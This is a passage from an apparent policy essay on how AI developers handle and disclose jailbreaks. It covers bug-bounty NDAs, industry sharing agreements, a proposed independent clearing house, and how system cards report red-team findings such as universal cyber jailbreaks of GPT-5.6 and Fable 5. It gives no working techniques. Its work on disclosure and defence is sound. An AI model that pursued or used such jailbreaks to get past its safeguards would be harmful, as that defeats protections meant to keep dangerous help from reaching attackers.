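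The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the public may learn that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it. Those facts could embarrass the company but would do little to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's terms, which give bounty participants no deadline, are also hard to reconcile with its own practice of setting one for software makers when it finds flaws in their products.

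Keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public only while few people know it, and other attackers may find it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each month that a criminal discovers an unfixed jailbreak. If the developer takes a month to fix it, the chance that a criminal discovers it first is 5%, but if the developer takes a year, the chance is 46%. An NDA with no deadline gives the developer no reason to fix the jailbreak sooner.

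Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, announced on 30 June 2026, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme doesn't pay for submissions, even though Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels could lead people to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

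Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is more open about cyber than biology because the shutdown of Fable 5 put it under pressure. Another, better reason may be that dangerous biological information stays dangerous after the model is repaired. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but not permanently banning any mention that someone found a jailbreak.

### Telling every affected company

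Some companies already share jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. About a year after the forum announced the agreement, its *Progress Update* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety procedures. The forum has built a system to keep this information confidential and avoid breaking competition law, and it planned to try sharing with companies outside the forum.

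The update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared or the number that led to repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the agreement makes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Because the agreement passes information between companies, it helps an outside researcher only after one of those companies has accepted the researcher's report.

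*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many asked for the model's name but not for details that developers need to reproduce the problem, such as the version and whether the person used the developer's website or another firm's product.

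Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free tool that creates one standard report for many recipients. It has six required questions and shows others only when relevant. The researcher can download the report or choose developers, coordinators and databases to receive it. At its launch in July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

CERT/CC plans to review reports received through FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a centre would pass standard reports to everyone affected.

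Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house with more power. It would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade every jailbreak by the same published standard. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the developers limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Developers would pay for the bounties. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

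Unlike a shared form, this would stop developers from grading reports about their own models and prevent any single company from keeping a jailbreak secret indefinitely. The published counts would need careful reading, though, because a model that more people attack will have more reported jailbreaks even if it is no weaker.

The clearing house would also create a risk, because criminals and spies would want to steal its large collection of working jailbreaks. Anyone who receives a report could leak it too. If a report goes to 12 organisations and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. The clearing house could reduce the risk of leaks by testing each technique itself and telling only the companies whose models are vulnerable.

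It would also need a rule for companies that don't respond, or the slowest developer would decide when everyone else could publish. When the deadline passes, the clearing house could announce that a particular model still has a serious jailbreak without revealing the technique. This would pressure the developer and warn its customers, while telling attackers much less than full publication would.

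Delaying disclosure until an open-weight model is repaired makes no sense, because the repair would never reach every copy. Publishing a jailbreak also does less additional harm, since users can remove the safeguards anyway. But if the same technique works on closed models, their developers still need time to respond.

### What system cards tell the public

Most of what the public learns about residual risk comes from system cards, which the developers write themselves. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the company tries to make them take considerable time and effort to find. The summary in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 says that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Readers can't estimate the risk from either statement, but both cards give more useful details later.

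| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AISI and four private organisations, which the card does not name | UK AISI, bounty participants, three named companies and one unnamed partner |
| Time spent | More than a month for the private testers; no total for UK AISI | About 1,000 hours for the public bounty; about five days on one technique for one company and 20 hours in all for another |
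| Access | Live classifier results and the safety monitor's reasoning; exact policy wording for UK AISI | Limited tools for bounty participants, most of whom attacked a different model with similar safeguards |
| Main findings | UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | UK AISI got answers to single requests within hours and some steps of longer attacks about two days later |
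| State at release | OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones | UK AISI was still testing |

These details can change what a headline figure means. News coverage described the bounty's 1,000 hours as time spent on Fable 5, but according to the card, the public bounty used Claude Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, or 36 seconds per attempt. Participants had no direct programming access for automated attacks and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

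To its credit, Anthropic published those limitations. It also predicted that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a claim that testers could prove wrong. The prediction would be better if Anthropic had said what would count as failure. UK AISI's quick success with single requests counts against it, but the institute's trouble completing long attacks supports it.

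OpenAI reports a more worrying result less prominently. The card opens with the six most important things to know, which include the intensive testing but not the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found. Those appear much later, in the section on safeguards. OpenAI also concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't specify how much risk would be too much.

Anthropic's card reproduces UK AISI's findings in the institute's own words, including a warning that the times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. A company that paraphrases its testers could easily leave out that warning. The public saw US CAISI's later praise for the safeguards only in Anthropic's words. Readers would learn more if the institutes published their findings themselves, after giving the company time to fix the problems.

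Other developers do worse on a broader measure, how well they assess risk. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute used a panel of outside experts to grade companies on this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Even a C+ meant uneven quality and "little external input".

### Rewriting a vague statement

Suppose a developer writes, "Outside experts tested our cyber safeguards extensively and found them highly robust, with no universal jailbreak." The sentence could describe a year of work by a large team or an afternoon with a list of old prompts. A more useful version, with invented details, might read:

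> Five testers from an outside company spent 400 hours in March attacking the cyber safeguards we are releasing today. They could see our classifiers' scores, and we did not ban their accounts. We counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 15 of our 20 test tasks. They found none, but two techniques each worked on six tasks. We retrained the classifier to block both. The testers then tried ten variants they had not shown us, and three still worked. We are working on those three.

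Readers can now see how much effort the testers put into the search and what they would have counted as a universal jailbreak. They can also see that the fix was incomplete, which the original sentence obscured even though it might have been entirely true. An attacker learns that some variants still work, but not which ones or what tasks they can get the model to perform.

### What openness gives attackers

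OpenAI leaves some details out of its public card because attackers might find them useful, but its internal safety advisers saw a fuller report before the release. Withholding such details from the public is reasonable for prompts, classifier thresholds and descriptions of how an attack works.

Publishing how many hours a jailbreak took and how often it worked can also help attackers a little. A criminal who reads that experts broke a model within hours may decide it is worth trying, and comparisons between companies show which model is weakest. But a criminal can find the weakest model by trying several, and FAR.AI's tests showed that the weakest are easy to break. A hospital or a small government that wants to know whether a model is safe can't easily run such tests, so it gains more from published results than attackers do.

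The timing of disclosure matters most when a serious jailbreak has no fix yet. Publishing the technique then lets more attackers obtain it, which can also raise its rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale. The developer should still tell the government and other affected companies at once, because they can prepare without the public knowing the details. Anthropic has promised to notify the government and has agreed to take part in a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that the June 2026 executive order set up.

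Governments should also publish what they can. For example, once Fable 5's new classifier was in place, US officials could have said who had reproduced the reported jailbreak, what it unlocked that other models didn't provide, and whether variants still worked, without explaining how to carry it out.
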